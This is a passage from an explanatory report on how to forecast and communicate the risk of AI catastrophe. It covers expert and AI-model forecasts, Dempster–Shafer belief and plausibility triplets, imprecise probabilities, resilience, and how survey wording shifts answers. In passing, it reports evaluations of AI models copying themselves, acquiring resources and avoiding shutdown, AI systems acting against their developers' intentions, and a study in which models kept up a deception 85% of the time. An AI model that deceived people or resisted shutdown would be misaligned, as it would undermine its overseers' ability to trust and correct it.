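This may help explain why short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that looked for short-run questions bearing on the long-run disagreement. Among its 22 forecasters and experts, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments. They then said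 how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Even the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

Asking people in advance how they would react to evidence is a direct way of checking for placeholders, and the sceptics' 0.1% passed. They said it would rise to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave that finding only a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, so if x is their estimate without such a finding,

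0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

which makes x about 0.09%. The sceptics were open to evidence, but they expected to see almost none that would move them.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of outcomes that also included AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

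More recent forecasts of AI progress have repeated the errors of 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected rapid progress but found that his own forecasts were also too slow.

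### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford described, in which AI models do the forecasting. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the median answer from the four models that score highest on a general index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) adds that the forecasts run weekly, and that each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short rationale.

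Besides catastrophes, the models forecast the total harm from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Each level of harm is a number of deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. MIT FutureTech similarly asked human experts to spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030.

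Some of these forecasts can be checked fairly soon against how often smaller disasters happen. Using smaller disasters to estimate the risk of the largest ones is harder. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people turn out to happen once a decade. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident five times rarer, one that kills at least 100 million people happens about once in 31,000 years. If each step makes it only three times rarer, it happens about once in 2,400 years. A few years of data on small accidents might not distinguish these two cases, and a superintelligent AI that escaped human control might not fit either pattern.

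AIRO's figures for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, as of 10 September 2026, can be set beside human medians for similar questions:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

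The models' medians are very close to those of the XPT's experts four years earlier. The models may have reached similar conclusions from newer evidence. Or they may have picked up the published figures in training or found them on the web, in which case their agreement is little extra evidence. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a disagreement the median doesn't show. All four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share some errors.

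The institute defends AI forecasts by noting that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he adds that these are usually specialised systems, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, the kind AIRO uses, are about six months behind. He also considers AI progress an exception. In the summer of 2026, he writes, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes) by the end of the year, but AI solved one that autumn.

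Alexander also reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO uses such questions to connect risk with AI progress. Each model predicted the top score on the capabilities index for March 2027, then estimated the risk again assuming the score would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This raised the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. The models' median forecast for the index was 176, and anyone can check it against the actual score in March 2027.

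## The case for reporting ignorance separately from probability

A 25% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe can come from someone who has studied plenty of evidence and found that most of it points against one, or from someone who has hardly any evidence and is guessing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants experts to keep giving officials numbers, but not to use a single number for both how likely something is and how little they know.

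### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how confident you can be of rolling a star, you might say 1/6, because you know of one star. If they ask for the probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars. If they ask whether a star could plausibly come up, you might say 4/6, because the three unseen faces could all have stars too.

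The true chance must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. The answer 1/3 assumes that the unseen faces are like the seen ones, which may be wrong.

Looking at the die's hidden faces would remove your ignorance, but the roll would still be random. Risk analysts call the ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, so Lohn thinks probabilities often suit them. He thinks ignorance matters far more for AI catastrophes. He cites a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness in the models' behaviour, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

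### Belief and plausibility

Lohn takes his method from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the formal definitions. Ordinary probability theory divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows part of the total to go to a set of outcomes, for evidence that doesn't distinguish between them. The share given to a set B is its mass, m(B). The empty set gets zero, and all the masses add up to 1. The belief and plausibility of a set A are then

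Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A,

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A.

Plausibility is therefore 1 minus the evidence against A, or Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). For the die, "star" has a mass of 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and the set "star or blank" has 3/6 for the unseen faces. The belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. When nothing is unknown, all the mass goes to single outcomes, and belief and plausibility both equal the probability.

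The definitions make most sense when the evidence concerns a source's reliability. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, so the jury's belief in his guilt is 80%. The other 20% covers the possibility that she is unreliable. An unreliable accusation is no evidence of innocence, so the belief in his innocence is zero, which makes the plausibility of his guilt 100%.

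### One probability, many triplets

Lohn writes the three masses for an AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die, as before.

The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%. Lohn shows that very different triplets fit this figure:

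| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert with the upper triplet knows everything relevant and has strong grounds for thinking that humanity will survive, while an expert with the lower one knows almost nothing either way. If a little more evidence of danger changed the second expert's triplet to [0.003, 0.003, 0.994], her probability would jump from 25% to 50%. The triplet shows that her original 25% is close to being a placeholder.

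If an expert means p as a probability, an analyst can recover the triplet by also asking how plausible she considers catastrophe. Suppose she gives a probability of 25% and a plausibility of 70%. Then the evidence against catastrophe is N = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the evidence for it is C = pN/(1 − p) = 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is ignorance. But some people who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against. Lohn's formula would turn that into a probability of 100%, so the analyst has to find out what the expert meant.

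The sceptics in the same project said 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they know. Lohn doubts that this describes the actual groups. The worried forecasters cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, but given these arguments, they probably had different values for both C and N.

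### Combining two experts

In an example from the brief's appendix, expert A gives catastrophe 15% and expert B gives it 20%. Suppose that neither admits to any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each of A's masses by each of B's gives four products:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
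| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts contradict each other in two of the cells, which add up to a conflict of 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other cells by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Ron Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

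Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into about 4% because it treats the experts as independent sources and in effect starts from even odds, so each figure below 50% counts as further evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a prior of 1%, their figures would be evidence *for* catastrophe. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds would then give combined odds of (3/17 × 1/4) ÷ (1/99) ≈ 4.4, or a probability of about 81%.

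The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If it is all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, with a plausibility of 100%. An analyst who knows only the two experts' percentages could therefore report a belief of 3%, 4% or 32%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for AI risk, where experts have mostly read the same papers and argued with the same people. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which for two equally weighted experts takes the geometric mean of their masses and rescales if necessary. In his example, an analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of each triplet to ignorance, which lowers the experts' beliefs in catastrophe to 4.5% and 6%. Pooling then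 gives 5.2%, while Dempster's rule gives 7.8% because it treats the two opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Sentz and Ferson retell a well-known objection that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised to Dempster's rule in 1984. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales what remains, dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

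The result is partly the doctors' fault, because one ruled out concussion completely and the other ruled out meningitis completely. If both were right, only the tumour would be left. Few doctors deserve that much trust, and Shafer's remedy is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor is 99% reliable, the belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, a paper from the mid-1980s, also points out that a little discounting changes the result a lot. It identifies a deeper difficulty too, which is that the theory requires analysts to judge the sources' reliability as if they hadn't yet heard their opinions, so they can't treat strong disagreement as a sign that a source is unreliable.

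*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting the sources as a repair, because people do it only after they dislike the answer and because two equally reliable sources can still conflict. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty, but it assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which is little help to the patient. Philippe Smets proposed leaving the conflict unassigned to allow for the possibility that the right answer isn't on the list, as *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) explains.

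Dempster's rule can mislead even when a question has only two answers. If one expert is 99% sure of catastrophe and another is 99% sure of survival, the rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0], a 50% probability with no ignorance, which is what one would report for a fair coin. Lohn concedes that combination rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that none is always best. When experts are sharply divided, it is probably safer to publish their separate triplets.

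### Elga's two bets

Many philosophers represent ignorance with a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's state of belief to a committee in which each member holds a precise probability that the evidence permits. The members all give a well-tested coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but for a coin of unknown bias their probabilities range from 0 to 100%.

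Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range. Suppose Dana's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%, and she cares only about money. Someone tells her in advance that he will offer her two bets, one after the other. Bet A costs her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather.

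If the probability of rain is p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will therefore want at least one of the bets. But Dana's range runs from well below 40% to well above 60%, so on the most natural rule she may refuse either bet. If she refuses both, she gives up the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

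Elga considers several possible solutions. Dana could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she might as well have had a single probability. She could narrow her range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. She could also plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same money whether or not she refused Bet A, and money is all Dana cares about.

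Elga later conceded that one rule does survive. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) considers someone who chooses the option with the best average result at the least favourable probability in her range. Looking ahead, Dana would see that if she took Bet A, she would also want Bet B, because together they guarantee $5. If she refused Bet A, she would also refuse Bet B, which on its own could lose $7.50 on average. So she takes both. The drawback is that people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant.

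Other philosophers don't accept that refusing both bets has to be irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, difficulties with a sequence of decisions might not discredit ranges as descriptions of belief. A simpler answer for AI risk is that Elga's argument is about how an ideally rational person bets, whereas an expert who gives a minister a range is describing evidence. The minister can still settle on a single probability before deciding anything.

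### Deciding from a range

A decision-maker may find it difficult to act on a range. Suppose a council should build a flood barrier if the chance of a great flood is above 2%. It should build if the estimated range is 5% to 30%, but a range of 0.1% to 30% leaves the decision open. Supporters of ranges can reply that the wider range is still useful because it shows that the decision depends on something nobody has found out. The council could pay for a better survey of the river, though at some point it will have to choose.

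A cautious council might act on the plausibility figure, the top of the range. With AI, that would justify almost any precaution, because plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against something. An alien landing within ten years would also have high plausibility if nobody had looked into it. Lohn thinks "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" might lead governments to act more aggressively. They might, but a headline that calls extinction 99.7% plausible would be as misleading as any P(doom).

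Smets described evidence with ranges and converted them to a single "pignistic" probability only when somebody had to act. The conversion divides the ignorance equally among the outcomes it covers. For the die this gives 1/6 + 1/4, or about 42%. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which Lohn converts to 25%, it gives 49.9%. Almost all of that comes from the equal division, so the result is a new placeholder. A decision-maker may need such a number but should keep the triplet beside it.

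A range of probabilities can also be too wide for evidence to change. Suppose new evidence is ten times more likely if a dangerous AI system exists than if it doesn't. A range of 1% to 99% moves to about 9% to 99.9%, but a range of 0 to 100% doesn't move at all, because updating by Bayes' theorem can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. An expert who expresses complete ignorance with the full range will therefore keep that range however much evidence arrives, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

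### One number and its resilience

Gregory Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasters should instead give their best single number and say how far they would expect it to move if they learned or thought more. In his example, someone puts the chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and expects another five hours of work to move that estimate six percentage points up or down.

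Lewis objects to expressing doubt by rounding. Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth, which carries over into every later calculation. He also cites research in which sorting forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters' predictions less accurate. That is a good reason to keep the extra digits on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true for forecasts of extinction.

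Two coins show what resilience adds. One has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. If we apply the principle of indifference and assume that every possible bias of each coin was equally likely to begin with, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 50% for both coins.

| | Now | After one more head | After ten more heads in a row |
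|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested coin | 50% | 50.05% | 50.5% |
| Unknown coin | 50% | 66.7% | 91.7% |

For a single bet, the two numbers should be treated the same, but the difference matters to anyone who can wait and learn. A gambler who may toss the unknown coin once and then bet on whichever side came up will win two times in three, while a trial toss of the tested coin barely helps. Similarly, a government that can postpone a decision about AI should care whether another year of research would move an estimate from 10% to 11% or to 40%. Some people would rather bet on the tested coin even if they could learn nothing more. Resilience can't justify this preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but ranges can.

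The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to what he called weight. Keynes wrote of weight that "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it", and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. A commenter on Lewis's post names a 1977 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms as the earliest thorough academic treatment of resilience he knows of.

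Weight and resilience usually go together, but not always. An engineer may have studied an AI model for months and still give it a 50% chance of passing a decisive test tomorrow. Her estimate is based on a lot of evidence, but the test result will move it close to 0% or 100%.

Resilience has a practical advantage over triplets because it is easier to check. The forecaster who expected her forecast to move by six points can do the five hours of work and see how far it moves. Triplets are harder to check because a Brier score needs a single forecast, and someone who always answers [0, 0, 1] can never be wrong. Lohn admits that people have had more practice with probabilities and may be less accurate at judging belief and plausibility. He values triplets mainly for making experts explain themselves, and officials can get much of that benefit without any mathematics by asking his two additional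 questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

Experts who report how resilient their probability is, meaning how little they expect new evidence to change it, should also name findings that would change it and say by how much, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. A probability can be resilient because it rests on solid evidence or because the forecaster ignores whatever she reads, and these details can help readers tell which.

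## How the form of a survey question changes the answer

Katja Grace wants governments to hear what AI researchers think about extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore surveys that ask researchers about it. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement by measuring how far the answers move when only the answer scale or the wording changes.

### Anchoring

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked the participant whether the percentage of UN members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce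 the gap.

The number on the wheel acted as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards itself even though they had no reason to think it was relevant. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a measure of this pull, the anchoring index. It divides the gap between the two groups' median answers by the gap between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 36%.

The index is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if their answers move as far as the anchor does.

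Anchoring has replicated, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues published the results of Many Labs, a project that tried to replicate 13 effects with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. Two of the effects did not replicate. The project tested anchoring with four questions, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and found a larger effect than the original study had.

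Unlike a random number, the numbers in an AI risk survey's answer scale or list of examples can be informative. Someone who has never thought about what "one in a million" means may learn it from a list of rare events. If her answer falls after she reads the list, she may have corrected a mistake or anchored on the numbers in it.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions from the XPT, its tournament on existential risk. They gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

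The institute then asked the same group again, using a new form of question. People first read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000.

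The institute had changed two things at once, the examples and the way of writing the answer. A full experiment would have needed all four combinations:

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No list of rare events | 5% | No data |
| List of rare events | No data | 1 in 15 million |

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results disagreed about whether the rare examples or the odds format mattered more. One suspected the examples. Another thought that people mostly see odds used for unlikely things such as lotteries, and percentages for things such as elections, where most probabilities are between 5% and 95%. A third suggested an experiment. Some people would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in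 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

Even that experiment would leave out a third difference, which is that these people had already answered once. Being asked again, with a list of tiny probabilities, may have led them to think their earlier answers were too high. A cleaner design would give each form of the question to a separate, randomly chosen group.

The lower figures are hard to take literally as the respondents' true beliefs. A 1 in 15 million chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 corresponds, at a constant rate, to one extinction in about 1.2 billion years. Mammal species typically last around a million years, and the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. Few respondents can have believed that humanity was this safe from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and AI put together. More likely, many of them meant "very unlikely" both times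 and chose a number that sounded right in the format they were given.

A follow-up supports this reading. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on it. If the lowest example rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 300,000, the answer of someone who always picks the lowest one moves exactly as far, so her anchoring index is 100%. Her number is a placeholder, though it still conveys an opinion. Karger isn't sure how to interpret such people, who may be badly calibrated or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

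When he gave the interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the new format on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect both groups less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Another commenter replied that the effect on the public was so large that a smaller one could still be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' figure for AI by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

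### Questions with known answers

Nobody can check which format gives more accurate answers about extinction, but researchers can check this for rare events with good records. Karger's example is the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Researchers can ask different people that question in different formats and compare their answers with death statistics. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that this might not hold up.

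A question format that works for bee stings may not work for extinction from AI. People have heard of someone dying from a sting, and such deaths occur at a stable rate that a list of other causes of death can help them estimate. Respondents asked about extinction from AI must first decide whether it belongs on such a list.

The institute has since studied rare events with AI forecasters. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds, including an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused a simulated city, described it to the models and asked for the probabilities of events such as disasters. Then they ran the city forward 1,000 times from the same point and counted how often each event happened. This gave them a good estimate of the true probability, which is not available for any real-world forecast.

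On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, every model overestimated on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models did better than answering 5% every time would have, although that comparison is unfair because choosing 5% relies on knowing that the events are rare. The more capable models overestimated less. As with the college graduates, the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the question.

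Even a well-calibrated forecaster would show some of this overestimation, because Lee and colleagues selected the questions by their true probabilities. A forecaster who faces equal numbers of events with true probabilities of 1% and 9%, and can't tell them apart, should answer 5% to all of them. She would be right on average, but her answers would look five times too high to someone who examined only the 1% events. But selection alone is unlikely to explain an average answer of 30% for events that happen 1.5% of the time, since the description of each city included a log of all its disasters so far.

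These results give some reason to suspect that AIRO, the institute's project in which AI models forecast catastrophes, produces figures that are too high, but they can't show by how much. An event that happens once in a million runs would almost certainly not happen in 1,000 runs, so the simulations can't test whether the models can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

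### Buttons, sliders and an argument about music

A smaller change of format can also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%.

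People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. A blank text box also allows an answer of 0.5% but doesn't bring it to mind.

Buttons that offer ranges create a further problem, because an analyst has to convert each range into a single number. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean of each range when it calculated how much people changed their minds. For the 5–25% button this is √(5 × 25) ≈ 11%, whereas the ordinary midpoint is 15%. The poll's median answer was also 11%, and its mean was 24%. Few people would choose 11% themselves, so the median may simply be the 5–25% button after conversion. If so, using the midpoint would have made the published median 15%.

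Each person gave a probability, read one of eleven arguments about AI risk, and then answered the question again. One argument was a control. Its introduction presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did third worst at raising people's probabilities, yet people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts concluded that the control looked a lot like the other arguments, which weakens the case for treating a change in P(doom) as proof that an argument worked.

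The changes were small in any case. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. People using sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of these changes probably don't reflect a change of mind.

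In an earlier round, by contrast, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their probability from 26% to zero.

The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously. A commenter suggested this was because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at 5%, and many participants had already given a higher figure. Someone who had answered 25% would find the experts' 5% reassuring. This explanation fits the research on anchoring, but nobody has tested it. An easy test would be to change the 5% to 40% for half the participants.

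### When researchers expect human-level AI

The large survey of AI researchers used several versions of many questions and assigned them at random, so the effect of wording can be separated from differences between people. The median answer about extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Answers about dates differed much more between versions.

Half the researchers received a list of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by each. The other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve either way. One of the milestones was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who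 received probabilities expected a 50% chance of it within 17 years, while the answers of those who received years put a 50% chance 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Describing the milestone differently changed the answer even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Researchers have put occupations more than sixty years later than tasks in all three surveys, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

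Respondents may have understood the two questions differently. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had also given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may lead people to give a later date. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although they were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible.

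The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, but it took three. The question format that produces earlier dates would have been less wrong for this milestone, but format was not the main cause of the 24-year error.

Comparisons over time are more trustworthy, because the questions stayed almost the same. In 2022, the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 37 years away. A year later, even the researchers given the format that produces late dates put it 34 years away. The format effect is large, but it can't explain a change between two surveys that used the same formats. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' FAQ still listed those results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

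Answers to the extinction questions are more inconsistent than their medians suggest. In addition to one of the three versions, all respondents received a question that asked them to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. The mean for extinction or severe disempowerment was higher, at 16.2%, even though that question did not assume such machines will exist.

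The order should probably be the other way round, because assuming that the machines exist ought to raise the risk, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The most likely explanation is that people give lower figures when they divide 100 points among five outcomes than when they consider one outcome alone. Psychologists have found that people lean towards an equal split among the categories they are shown, so a questionnaire with three kinds of bad outcome and one good one might have produced a more pessimistic result.

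### Does 5% mean 5%?

If college graduates can say 5% and then 1 in 15 million, the researchers' 5% may also stand for something much smaller. Grace responds in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many researchers gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were all attempts to write a tiny number too. It would be equally strange if many researchers sincerely believed in a risk above 10% and almost none believed in one around 5%.

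The published figures allow a rough test. In the group that received the broadest version of the question, 47% of researchers gave at least 10%. If they all meant it, the true median could be below 1% only if half of all respondents believed the risk was below 1% and all of that half came from the other 53%. About 94% of that 53% would then have to mean less than 1%. Some of them did write 0% or 1%, but nearly all the rest would have to have written a higher number than they meant.

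The mean is even harder to move. Since the median was 5%, answers below 10% can have contributed at most about 2.8 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. Even if everyone who gave those answers really meant zero, the mean would still be above 13%. But the mean depends on the high answers, and some people write 50% when they mean that they don't know.

Grace's point about whole numbers is less convincing. The college graduates could also have entered 0% or 1% the first time, but their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. Rounding doesn't explain why they chose 5% over 1%, and whatever does explain it may have influenced the researchers too.

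She also argues that if examples of rare events really corrected people's estimates, she would expect those who think a lot about AI risk to come across such examples and lower their figures. But researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. This is some evidence against a large hidden error, though it is weakened because worry probably makes people think about the subject more.

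The XPT gives her better support. Its AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for AI-caused extinction by 2030 and 3% by 2100, so they could clearly write a small percentage when they meant one. Grace's respondents had less practice with probabilities than people who had signed up for months of forecasting, but they were far more used to numbers than the general public.

Grace adds that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable, and the comparison with a billion years of safety suggests she is right. On the evidence so far, a true median of 2% among researchers would not be surprising, but one in a million would be. The next survey could test this directly by giving half the researchers the "1 in X" format and the other half the usual one, with no examples for either group.

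### Who was asked

Surveys with different formats usually also have different respondents, so comparing their medians doesn't show whether the format or the respondents caused the difference. Medians from polls of the general public vary widely. Greenberg's 2017 studies gave medians for human extinction from 0.00001% to 1%, according to the forum post *public opinion about existential risk*. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the US and China, found a US median of 5% for extinction this century. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) mentions an earlier US poll in which the median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

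| Respondents | Event | Median |
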